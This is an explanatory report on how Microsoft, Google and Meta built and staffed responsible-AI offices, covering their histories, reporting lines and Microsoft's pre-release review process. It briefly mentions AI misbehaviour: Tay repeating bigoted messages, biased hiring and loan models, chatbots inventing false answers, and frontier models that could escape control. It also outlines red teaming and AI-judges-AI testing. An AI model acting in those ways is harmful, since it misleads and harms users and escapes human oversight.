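# Chief responsible AI officers and responsible-AI offices at Microsoft, Google and Meta

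## What responsible-AI offices are and how they began

A responsible-AI office is a central unit inside a technology company that writes the company's rules for artificial intelligence, reviews products against those rules, or does both. Microsoft, Google and Facebook (which became Meta in 2021) set up units for this work in 2018 and 2019. Microsoft still has its office, under a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Meta broke up its team in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, and Google split its review team in 2024, according to OODAloop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

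### Responsible AI and frontier risk

Responsible AI is the work companies do to prevent harms from AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy, unsafe advice and misuse. Industry definitions are looser. In *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum*, the analyst Nicholas McQuire described it as the principles, practices and tools that let a business deploy AI in an "ethical, transparent, secure and accountable manner". Microsoft's *Putting principles into practice* lists six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

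Hiring software is the usual example. Amazon built a program to screen résumés, and it learned to mark candidates down for signs that they were women, such as a degree from a women's college or membership in a women's club. *Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit*, a report by outside lawyers at Relman Colfax, explains that a program that learns from past applications and hires will repeat whatever preferences shaped them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a rejected applicant can't see it because the fault only shows when someone compares results across groups. Microsoft found a similar fault in a loan-scoring system it was developing with a large lender, when an audit before launch showed that the system had approved loans only for men.

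Frontier risk is the danger that the most capable AI models enable mass harm or escape human control. For example, a model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. A fairness audit would find nothing wrong with such a model if it treated every user alike and did exactly what they asked. The company would have to test whether the model has the dangerous knowledge and whether its safeguards hold, and then decide whether to release it. Responsible AI and frontier risk overlap on misuse, and one product can raise both concerns. But the companies designed their responsible-AI offices around the systems of 2018, which ranked posts, recognised faces and scored loan applicants.

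Some critics object to the term "responsible AI" because each company decides what it covers. Ellery Roberts Biddle, quoted in Karen Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), parodied the corporate attitude: "We'll make up the terms and then we'll follow them". The objection has some force, because a company can do careful work on bias, call that responsible AI, and leave its most harmful product decisions outside the definition.

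### Four kinds of unit

Press reports often call any group in this field an "AI ethics team". That label covers four kinds of unit with very different powers.

Some responsible-AI offices set requirements for the whole company, while others review individual products or deals against existing rules. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is the clearest example of the first kind, since it sets policy and co-wrote the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. It also reviews uses of AI that the company classes as sensitive, so it belongs to both kinds. Google's Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) reviewed projects against the company's published AI Principles.

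A research group studies the problems and develops methods, but usually has no say in what the company launches. Microsoft has one called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Google's best-known such group was the Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led.

Some responsible-AI specialists work inside product groups, alongside the engineers. At Microsoft, these include "Responsible AI Champs", whom company leaders appoint within engineering and sales teams to spot problems and help colleagues assess them (Microsoft, 2021). Facebook used a version of this approach for its most contentious problem, the effect of post ranking on misinformation. A spokesperson told Hao that this work was spread among the teams with expertise in each part of the platform.

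Several units don't fit the scheme well. Microsoft's Aether committee only gives advice. Its engineering group RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering) builds the systems and tools that help product teams follow the rules. Facebook's Responsible AI team was a hybrid that did research, built tools for measuring bias and wrote guidelines, but product teams did not have to use the guidelines or the main tool when Relman Colfax examined them in 2020.

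The confusion in the press is understandable because people and names move between teams. Sarah Bird was a founding researcher of FATE, worked on AI fairness at Facebook, and then served on Aether, according to a speaker biography from O'Reilly (2019). Before Jen Gennai founded RESIN, she founded an "Ethical ML" team in Google's Trust and Safety department, according to Stanford Law School. That team was separate from the Ethical AI research team. The distinctions matter most when a company closes a team. Product reviews can continue as before if a research group is shut, but closing a review team may leave the published principles in place with nobody assigned to apply them.

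### Microsoft: a committee, then an office

Microsoft's account of its responsible-AI history starts with Tay, a chatbot it released on 23 March 2016 that learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. Within 24 hours, users had realised this and were sending it bigoted messages, which it repeated. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* calls the episode a wake-up call for a company that had few internal procedures for governing such technology. About three months after Tay's release, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an article in *Slate* arguing for strict safeguards in AI development.

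The first body to come out of this was Aether, short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research". Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, founded it with Brad Smith, the company's president. The *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website dates the founding to 2016 and calls 2017 the committee's first year. *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says the two men formed it in 2017. Natasha Crampton, who now heads the Office of Responsible AI, also counts from 2017 in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. The dates are compatible if the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and it began work in 2017.

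Aether brought together people from research, engineering, law and policy. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed a test for "sensitive" uses of AI, those that could injure someone, affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, or infringe human rights. Projects that met the test had a special review before deployment. The committee's work also contributed to the six principles Microsoft published in 2018.

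The new process's hardest early case was a California police department's request to run facial recognition in real time on officers' body cameras and on dashboard cameras. Microsoft judged this premature and turned the deal down, which it describes as drawing a red line "as early as 2018". That same year, the company had to deal with its own facial recognition software failing to recognise certain skin tones. Crampton later said that this failure and Tay had been "instrumental" in shaping the rules, according to CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI*.

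Nobody had to follow Aether's advice. It could neither make policy nor enforce it, as ITPro noted, and Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI to do both. The office probably began in 2019, although ITPro dates it to 2018. Horvitz and Crampton both give 2019, Crampton has led the office since July 2019, and Microsoft counts its sensitive-use reviews from that month. The company announced the office in January 2020 as a unit of its legal and corporate affairs department. By then the first version of the Responsible AI Standard had been in internal trials for some months.

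The office took over the sensitive-use reviews from Aether. It also became responsible for setting company-wide policy, preparing staff and customers to follow it, and arguing Microsoft's case on AI policy to governments. Aether went back to advising on new problems. Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, described the office to ITPro as the "governance complement" to the committee.

The title of Chief Responsible AI Officer is harder to date than the office. A conference biography, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton*, lists Crampton as the first holder "since 2019". McQuire, writing about a Microsoft event in Brussels in March 2020, used the title in a photo caption but wrote "Chief AI Responsibility Officer" in the text. The version of the same article that CCS Insight posted on 19 March 2020 calls Crampton only the head of the division, as does ITPro's article from that spring.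 The title was therefore in use by about March 2020, but writers did not yet use it consistently. The 2019 date may be when Crampton took charge of the office.

### Google: Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google created its review team after staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 that used machine learning to help analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones. Google won a contract for the programme that September through another contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that kept Google's name out of view. Executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept (2018) reported.

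Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. By April, about 4,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Trushaa Castelino, 2018). About a dozen people resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting in April that the company was drafting ethical principles. According to Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, Greene promised to take on no more work like Maven until the principles were in place and apologised for having signed the Maven contract without them. On 1 June Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, though the company did not rule out other military AI work.

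Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They committed the company to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance, as Kevin Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported. (Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.)

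Google may have had at least a draft of its AI Principles before the protest that most accounts credit with producing them. According to Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai*, Gennai and a group of experts wrote the principles in 2017, before the press revealed the contract. If that date is right, it would fit Greene's apology, which was for signing a contract before any such rules were in force. The protest would then have quickly turned an internal project into a public promise. It may also have led Google to add the weapons clause, but the profile does not make this clear.

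Gennai set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. By that December, Google described it as the first stage of a formal review of "new projects, products and deals", with harder cases going to a group of senior experts and a council of executives. The team included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Google also held back a general-purpose facial recognition service for outside developers until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

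### Facebook: a lab with a vague brief

Facebook's team grew out of a data scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken personal data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had led the group that spread machine learning through Facebook's products.

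Sources disagree about when this team began, largely because it changed its name. Hao, who interviewed Quiñonero at length, dates it to April 2018, when it was called the Society and AI Lab and had five members. In 2020 it merged with a team working on data privacy, and the combined group took the name Responsible AI. Relman Colfax's auditors support Hao's date, writing in July 2020 that Facebook had been building its responsible-AI work "over the last two years". IBTimes UK gives 2019, which matches neither the founding nor the renaming, though the team was growing by then and Rachad Alao, its engineering director, joined in April of that year.

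The lab's founders meant to write guidelines for product teams first, and hoped the lab would later become the place where Facebook evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke the guidelines. The lab got few resources in its first months. That changed after Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of suppressing conservative views in August 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero on 20 September, for the first time since the lab's creation, and made bias in AI the lab's top priority. The lab then got more money and staff.

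### Regulation and customers

Expected regulation also played a part, most visibly at Facebook. Schroepfer predicted that Congress would soon pass laws against algorithmic discrimination, and Hao argues that the company favoured work on bias because it could help Facebook avoid rules that would slow its growth. Facebook denies this, and a spokesperson told Hao that the company had created the team simply because it was the right thing to do. Different people in the company may have had different motives, but the timing of Zuckerberg's meeting suggests that political pressure strongly influenced which problem the company funded.

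Regulation influenced Microsoft less directly. Its office had been at work since July 2019, so it could not have been a response to the European Commission's white paper on regulating AI, published in February 2020. Privacy law was an earlier influence. Microsoft says it copied the structure it already used for privacy, security and accessibility, which has a central hub and representatives throughout the business. It also credits its experience with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for its emphasis on building rules into engineering tools.

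Microsoft also had a commercial reason, since it sells AI to other businesses and those businesses had begun to worry about it. In a 2019 survey of senior technology buyers by CCS Insight, where McQuire worked, almost half ranked the transparency of AI systems and their ability to keep data secure among their most important requirements. McQuire thought the responsible-AI programme was helping Microsoft win trust for its cloud business, but acknowledged that a cynic might see the whole effort as a way to sell more cloud services.

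## Rank, reporting lines and staffing

Microsoft put its responsible-AI office in its legal department. Google divided the work between its global affairs division and its research organisation, and Facebook gave it to a machine-learning specialist chosen by the chief technology officer. These choices affected which executives each unit's head could reach and whether engineers had any reason to listen to the unit.

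| Unit | Place in the company | Head | Executives above the unit | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | Legal and corporate affairs (at its launch) | Natasha Crampton, vice president | Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, through the Responsible AI Council | No separate figure; over 400 in a much wider "community" at the end of 2023 |
| Google: Responsible Innovation (RESIN), 2018–2024 | Global affairs; Office of Compliance and Integrity from 2022 | Jen Gennai, director | Kent Walker, senior vice president | Roughly 30 |
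| Google: responsible-AI research centre, from 2021 | Google AI | Marian Croak, vice president | Jeff Dean, senior vice president | No figure; Google promised to double its AI ethics team |
| Facebook (later Meta): Responsible AI, 2018–2023 | Begun at the request of the chief technology officer | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (founder) | Mike Schroepfer, chief technology officer | Five at the start |

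### The head of Microsoft's office

Crampton came to the job as a lawyer. According to a UN Global Compact speaker biography, Crampton worked for law firms in Australia and New Zealand, specialising in copyright, privacy and internet safety, and then spent seven years in Microsoft's subsidiaries there, helping customers in heavily regulated industries move to the cloud. Crampton then became lead counsel to the Aether committee, and has also served, in a personal capacity, on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. This legal background is good preparation for writing rules that engineers across a large company have to follow, and for explaining them to governments. It is less useful for judging whether a particular safeguard in a particular model works, for which the office relies on Microsoft's researchers and engineers.

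The word "chief" makes the post sound more senior than it is. Crampton's title is vice president and Chief Responsible AI Officer. Scott, the chief technology officer, is an executive vice president, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The people who represent the company's divisions on its Responsible AI Council are corporate vice presidents, normally a grade above vice president at Microsoft. Crampton therefore sets rules for divisions whose leaders are mostly more senior, and needs support from higher up to enforce those rules.

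Crampton's own manager is harder to identify. She and Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president of the Trusted Technology Group, both signed *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a blog post presenting the company's annual account of this work (Hutson and Crampton, 2025), but that doesn't establish that Crampton reports to Hutson.

Most roles at the next level down are also in law and policy. Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director who used to run Microsoft's cybersecurity policy team, leads the office's global public policy team, according to Microsoft's staff profile. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* lists Mike Jackson as the office's head of AI governance, enablement and legal. Another team handles sensitive uses and emerging technologies.

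Microsoft also has a senior responsible-AI post in engineering. Sarah Bird, one of FATE's founding researchers, is chief product officer for responsible AI. The title is similar to Crampton's, but Bird works on the product side. At a lower rank, Steph Ballard, director of responsible AI practice, helps set baseline security requirements for the teams building AI. Ballard trained in designing technology around human values, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026).

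### The council and the board

Crampton's support from senior leadership comes largely through the Responsible AI Council, which Scott leads jointly with Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. A chart in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) shows the board at the top, followed by the council, then the Office of Responsible AI, with research, policy and engineering at the bottom. Joint leadership makes sense because it would be hard to get engineers to accept a rule that only the policy side wanted, and Scott can speak for them.

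By 2026 the council was holding oversight meetings every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including sales and engineering. Under them, selected leaders in each division turn policy changes into work for their staff, and champions in product groups help with the daily details. If Microsoft adopted a new rule for AI agents that remember their users, for example, the division's vice president would answer for it on the council, a divisional leader would plan how to apply it, and a champion would explain it to the engineers building the agent.

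The council meets four times a year, so it has little time for individual products. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI in the year to June 2026, or more than 600 for every council meeting. The council can set the direction and debate the hardest questions, but people lower down must make nearly all the decisions. Corporate vice presidents on the council can't easily ignore a rule they have accepted in front of Smith and Scott, but they also have products to launch and a say in how strict the next rule will be.

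Microsoft's board is involved in responsible AI through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. In 2024 Microsoft described the committee as providing oversight and guidance on responsible-AI policies and programmes. According to the 2026 report, the committee is in regular contact with the company's responsible-AI leaders, which lets directors follow progress and consider AI in wider discussions of strategy and risk. This gives directors a source of information besides the executives who run the product groups. As its name suggests, the committee also handles many other matters, and Microsoft does not describe it as approving or refusing particular releases.

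### Counting the staff

At the end of 2023 Microsoft had over 400 people in what it calls its responsible AI community, up from 350 six months earlier. The community extended beyond Crampton's office to research, policy, engineering, sales and other functions, and "more than half" of its members worked on responsible AI full-time. It included over 140 champions, more than 50 of whom had joined that year.

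At least 200 people worked full-time on Microsoft's responsible-AI programme, but not all of them worked for Crampton. Some built shared tools and infrastructure. Others assessed whether products were ready to launch, or did red teaming, which means attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Crampton's office is the programme's policy arm, so it must have been a good deal smaller than 200, but Microsoft did not give its size separately.

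Google's RESIN was a single team of roughly 30 staff, but it also had help from outside the team. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reported 423 volunteers called Principles Pioneers in 98 offices, up from 75 at the end of 2021. They advised on the AI Principles and tested products for unfairness and threats to human rights. Google lets employees spend up to a fifth of their working hours on such projects if their managers agree. If every Pioneer had used the full allowance, together they would have done the work of about 85 full-time staff, nearly three times the size of RESIN. The true figure may have been far lower.

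Microsoft's 400 and Google's 30 cover different groups, so they don't show that Microsoft put 13 times as many people on the job. Microsoft's figure includes part-time staff and engineers. Google's leaves out the Pioneers, the research centre, and the people who ran separate AI ethics reviews for its cloud, devices and health businesses. A fair comparison would need either the size of Crampton's office or a Google total that uses Microsoft's definition.

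### Google's two chains of command

RESIN began in global affairs, the division under Kent Walker. Walker announced Google's review structure in 2018, as WinBuzzer reported. The Machine Learning Week conference billed Jen Gennai as "Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs". Gennai had led user research in the Trust and Safety department and was neither a lawyer nor an AI researcher by background, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

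In 2022 Google enlarged the RESIN team and moved it into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called this a "milestone moment" that would allow more centralised governance across all its product areas. That year RESIN also revised its risk assessment method, borrowing practices from the compliance office and the company-wide risk managers, and adapted the method to laws it expected in the United States and the European Union.

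A director has limited influence over senior executives, so RESIN looked for other ways to reach them. It started a fellowship that trained business leaders in the AI Principles, and the first group had sixteen executives from ten product areas, including YouTube and the cloud business. Harder cases could also go to the executive council Google had set up in 2018. Still, training sixteen executives gives much less influence over a company than a standing council of vice presidents who are accountable for their divisions.

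Google's research side had a separate reporting line. In February 2021, two months after Timnit Gebru's disputed exit, Google put the Ethical AI team and its other fairness groups under Marian Croak, Fortune reported. The fairness groups included people working on computer vision and language, and engineers who built fairness products. Croak was a vice president of engineering who had been working on site reliability, the job of keeping Google's services running. She now reported to Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google AI. Megan Kacholia, the manager staff had criticised over Gebru's departure, no longer oversaw the researchers.

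Croak's appointment was partly an attempt to restore calm. Days after Gebru left, Croak had moderated a meeting between Dean and Kacholia and a group of researchers and members of Google's network of Black employees. In a video announcing the new job, Croak spoke of "dissension" in the field over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and hoped for a more diplomatic conversation. The reorganisation gave the researchers a new manager and a clearer structure, but Dean remained in charge above them.

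Google gave Croak, who ran research and engineering, a higher rank than Gennai, whose team checked products against the company's published principles. They presented Google's annual report together in *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023), which Croak signed as vice president for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology and Gennai as a director. Croak also signed *Why we focus on AI* (Manyika, Dean and colleagues), a statement from about the same time, with four other leaders, including Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

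### Who leads the work at Google now

Google has no single counterpart to Crampton. Its nearest equivalents are two vice presidents, Laurie Richardson of Trust and Safety and Helen King, who is responsible for responsible AI at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. They signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), replacing Croak and Gennai, who had been the signatories three years earlier. Both new signatories outranked Gennai's old post, though a signature is only a rough guide to who runs something.

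Google also reviews models and applications separately. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), while the applications built on them go through central expert reviews and several launch forums of their own. This allows people who understand a model closely to examine it. But a problem caused by combining a model with an application could be missed, because each set of reviewers might reasonably expect the other to catch it.

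The AGI Futures Council is at the top, and consists of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Serving on the council brings directors closer to the discussion than an occasional briefing would. But its brief is narrower than that of Microsoft's council, which oversees the whole responsible-AI programme.

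### Facebook's technical managers

Meta appears never to have had a chief responsible AI officer. The team's known early leaders, Quiñonero and Rachad Alao, were technical managers. Unlike Crampton, for example, both had inside knowledge of the systems in question.

The lab struggled to get attention, and Schroepfer's backing did not bring it much money or staff until Zuckerberg took an interest. A direct line to the chief executive helped the lab more than a grand title would have, but it also meant that Zuckerberg's interests determined what the lab worked on. The lab had no rulebook or board committee of its own to counter them.

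### What each position gives and costs

An office in the legal department can write rules for the whole company, and its head routinely deals with regulators and senior executives. But the office is removed from the people who write the code. Much of Microsoft's structure looks like an attempt to bring the two closer together. For example, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, and policy staff, engineers and researchers together maintain the guidance that translates its requirements into engineering terms.

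The office also needs these people to tell it about sensitive uses it should review. According to Microsoft, members of the responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the sensitive-use cases it reviewed in the year to June 2026. Someone working on a customer's project is likely to notice a sensitive use well before a lawyer at headquarters does.

Product teams are used to answering questions from compliance departments, but those questions are usually about whether a product breaks a rule. Many of Google's AI Principles instead required judgements, such as whether a product's benefits to society substantially exceeded its foreseeable risks. RESIN could still make such judgements after the move because it kept its ethicists and human rights specialists, but they were now a small, unusual group in a department with a different main job.

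Researchers have more freedom to choose what they study, but less influence over what the company does with their findings. A member of Google's research organisation told Tech Brew (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022) that ethics staff had to persuade product teams that their help would make the product better. When they failed, the teams didn't work with them, and "it's not like they stop making the product". Croak's rank could not solve this, because a vice president in one division has no authority to delay another division's launch.

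Tulsee Doshi, who worked in Croak's division, told Tech Brew that the reorganisation had brought more leadership and "top-down visibility" within Google, and that a single organisation made it easier to agree on a mission. It is less clear whether the reorganisation brought the promised staff. A year after Google said it would double the team, the company was still giving few details.

Embedded staff have access to engineers that researchers and lawyers lack. They see designs early and can often get a fault fixed without a formal review. But the product group pays their salaries, and their managers have launch dates to meet. Even the part-time schemes have this weakness. A Google manager could refuse to let an employee spend a day a week as a Pioneer, and at Microsoft senior leaders choose the champions for their own organisations. A champion who keeps holding up launches may be replaced,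 and that possibility can make champions cautious even if no one threatens them.

Microsoft has nevertheless favoured spreading the work through the company. In 2023 it dissolved a team called Ethics and Society, laying off seven people and moving most of the team elsewhere in the company. Crampton said the decision reflected Microsoft's experience of "the most effective organizational structures" for getting its practices adopted (Mackie, 2023, *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*). This fits the champions network, and it is plausible that rules are adopted more widely when each product group has a colleague promoting them than when one separate team does. But Crampton was defending her employer's decision, Microsoft kept its central office, and outsiders cannot check the experience she cited.

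## How Microsoft reviews AI systems and uses before release

Microsoft's main check on an AI product is a review before launch. The team building the product answers factual questions about it, and an internal tool uses the answers to set a risk level and select the rules that apply. The team then identifies who could be harmed, tests the system and adds safeguards. Experts from outside the team review the results before release. The Office of Responsible AI also runs a Sensitive Uses review for uses of AI that could seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights.

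### The Responsible AI Standard

The rules come from the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft first wrote in 2019. According to Microsoft's guide to the standard, a working group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version. That version, which Microsoft (2022) published in June, turns the company's six principles into 17 goals, most of which come with a numbered list of things teams must do. Under the three fairness goals, for example, a system should work about as well for one group of people as for another, keep gaps between groups small when it helps allocate things like loans or jobs, and avoid stereotyping or demeaning people.

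The 2022 version works best for systems with a definite purpose. Teams must list each "intended use" of a system and show evidence that it is fit for that use. This is a good test for dubious products. Microsoft (2022) applied it to software that claims to infer people's emotions, which can run without errors and still fail to measure what its makers promise. Listing the uses of a chatbot is much harder because people can ask it about anything.

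In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. These follow a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A team must identify what could go wrong, measure how often it happens and how well the safeguards work, reduce the risk, and repeat the process after launch. Over the next two years Microsoft issued further guidance on newer features, such as assistants that retain information about their users and agents that operate a computer.

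Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard and brought several of these separate policies into it. The company described the new version in its latest transparency report, published at the start of September 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*). Expected regulation clearly influenced the rewrite, since staff reviewed more than 100 laws and proposed laws while preparing it.

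The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers, and has separate requirements for models, for the platforms people use to build with those models, and for finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its own employees or uses in its websites and products. Microsoft knows less about how another company built its application, so teams start from that company's documentation. They then assess the risks of their own planned use and record any remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead.

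The Developer Chapter has two types of requirements. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its features or uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements cover those cases, including agents and the most capable models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems with the most significant hacking abilities, which get some of the company's strictest controls. Teams also receive the rules in the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft's procedure for its most dangerous models, as scenario requirements.

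For example, a chatbot that only answers questions about printers might need to meet little more than the core requirements. If it could hold open-ended conversations and remember people from day to day, it would also come under the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its makers would then have to stop it from behaving as if it were human, set limits that discourage emotional dependence, and strengthen protection for young users.

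This design lets Microsoft change the rules for agents without revising the rest of the Standard, which is sensible when agents are changing so fast. It also makes the first classification more important, because a team that doesn't notice that a scenario applies to its product may never apply the extra requirements.

### Questions, routing and the impact assessment

Microsoft recently changed how it makes that first classification. Employees now answer what Microsoft calls "a small set of fact-based questions", and the tool automatically sends them the requirements for their product's level of risk. Microsoft doesn't list the questions, but it probably wants factual ones because engineers can answer them more reliably. An engineer can say whether a product remembers its users, for example, but deciding whether it is "high risk" takes judgement, and a launch date gives the engineer a reason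 to decide that it isn't.

Some screening questions check for uses of AI that the European Union bans. Before the first bans took effect in February 2025, Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find out whether any existing system might fall under them. Experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. Microsoft then kept the questions in the tool for new systems, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

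Any such system relies on the team's own answers, which may be wrong if the team misunderstands a question or become outdated if it later adds a feature. Microsoft has introduced quality controls to check that products follow the right route, but it hasn't explained how these controls work or how often they find a mistake.

In the impact assessment, a team describes in detail what it is building and whom it could harm. The 2026 report only summarizes the new rules, so the 2022 documents are still the best guide to the details, though some may have changed. Under the 2022 Standard, a team must complete the assessment early and get every required approval before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

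The template Microsoft (2022) released begins with the system's purpose, features, languages and locations. For each intended use, the team lists the people affected, including those who don't use the system, and records how each could benefit or be harmed. The team also rates how proven the technology is, how complex the task is, how unpredictable the setting is, and how much control people keep. The control scale ranges from people only responding to error alerts to someone having to approve the system's output before it can proceed.

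The team then has to describe predictable mistakes, including false alarms and missed cases, and how they would affect the people concerned. It must also consider how someone could misuse the system, deliberately or by accident, and whether the consequences would be worse for marginalised groups. Near the end, it lists all the harms in one table and matches them to the goals in the Standard that might reduce them. It is supposed to discuss any remaining harms with its likely reviewers.

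Each division's compliance process determines who those reviewers are. The template sets a low minimum, which is that the product manager should check that the assessment is complete, but a division can demand more. Reviewers sign a statement that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". This describes how the team wrote the assessment, so a reviewer could honestly sign it while thinking the product was a bad idea.

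### Tests and release criteria

Before testing, the team must set the thresholds for a pass, which the 2022 Standard calls Responsible Release Criteria. For fairness, the team can set a minimum level of performance for every group and must set a maximum gap between groups. Microsoft does not set the numbers centrally, because an error rate that is harmless in a music app could be dangerous in a hospital.

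Suppose a team building speech transcription software decides that accuracy for speakers of any accent should be no more than five percentage points below accuracy for the best-served group. Tests then show a gap of eight points for one accent. Under the Standard, the team has to reconsider its training data and design to try to close the gap, with advice from a company lawyer on the trade-offs. If a gap remains, the team records any factors that justify it, such as background noise, and tells customers about it, but the fairness requirements do not oblige the team to cancel the launch.

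Other goals work similarly. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For a sensitive use, it must also consult the Office of Responsible AI. A team that misses its reliability criteria must reconsider what the system is for. This flexibility is reasonable for small shortfalls, since no system performs perfectly for everyone. But it also makes the release criteria weaker than their name suggests, because a team that misses the criteria it wrote may still be able to release the system.

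Teams must also prepare for failures that nobody predicted. The Standard requires them to record how long it would take to withdraw the whole system, to switch off a single feature, and to get an updated model to every user.

Microsoft does some of the testing centrally. For generative AI, it uses one model to simulate a hostile user in conversations with the system under test. A second model flags replies that break Microsoft's rules, following instructions from human experts. Staff compare a sample of its decisions with human judgments, and calculate how much of the system's output is harmful. This method can cover far more conversations than people could read. However, the results depend on the second model, and Microsoft's own researchers have found that using one AI system to judge another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

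The AI Red Team, a central group independent of the product teams, attacks new or high-impact products. It carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Microsoft now reviews thousands of generative AI products and features a year, so most of them must rely on automated tests and on the product teams' own attempts to break them.

The last step before launch is expert review. In 2024 Microsoft said that senior experts read each team's evaluations and safeguards and make "any further recommendations or requirements". If they find gaps, they work with the product team and its leaders to "agree on further mitigations and next steps". This wording suggests that the experts can insist on some things but try to negotiate a solution that the product's leaders will accept.

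### Sensitive Uses and emerging technologies

A use of AI needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three conditions:

- It could have a serious effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that decides which patients get priority for healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. A system that warns factory workers of danger qualifies, because someone could get hurt if it stayed silent.
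- It could restrict or undermine human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces are an example, as they could limit people's freedom to assemble.

The first condition seems to have become broader. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that appears to describe an older procedure, refers to AI that might directly result in the "denial" of services such as insurance or housing. The 2022 template covers anything that could affect a person's access to those services "or the terms on which they are provided". Software that raises someone's insurance premium would clearly meet the newer test, but its makers could have argued that it did not meet the older one because nobody had been denied a service.

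Employees must report any use that meets one of the conditions, and the champions in product groups often help them recognise such uses. The team behind Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, decided with its champion that the product might qualify and reported it early in development. The Sensitive Uses team confirmed that it did and helped identify the risks, including the risk that analysts would come across offensive material. The product now shows such material only when an analyst asks for it.

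The Sensitive Uses team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. It can take especially difficult cases to the Sensitive Uses Panel, which draws on experts in human rights, privacy and other fields from across the company. Reviews result in project-specific requirements that often go beyond the Standard.

In 2023, for example, reviewers noticed that chatbots would give believable but false answers to questions outside the material they had been given. A staff benefits chatbot might invent an answer about a colleague's job performance. The remedies included limiting the questions the chatbot would answer, checking that its answers came from the right documents, and blocking its access to private data.

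Reviewers also see new technologies before the company has rules for them. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched the Emerging Technologies program to study features such as memory and computer-use agents, and to give teams "early steer" guidance until formal policy covers them. The same staff had already drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents in 2024. Under the new Standard, the office can later turn this guidance into a scenario requirement. Microsoft doesn't explain what happens if a team ignores the guidance before it becomes a requirement.

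### Copilot Cowork

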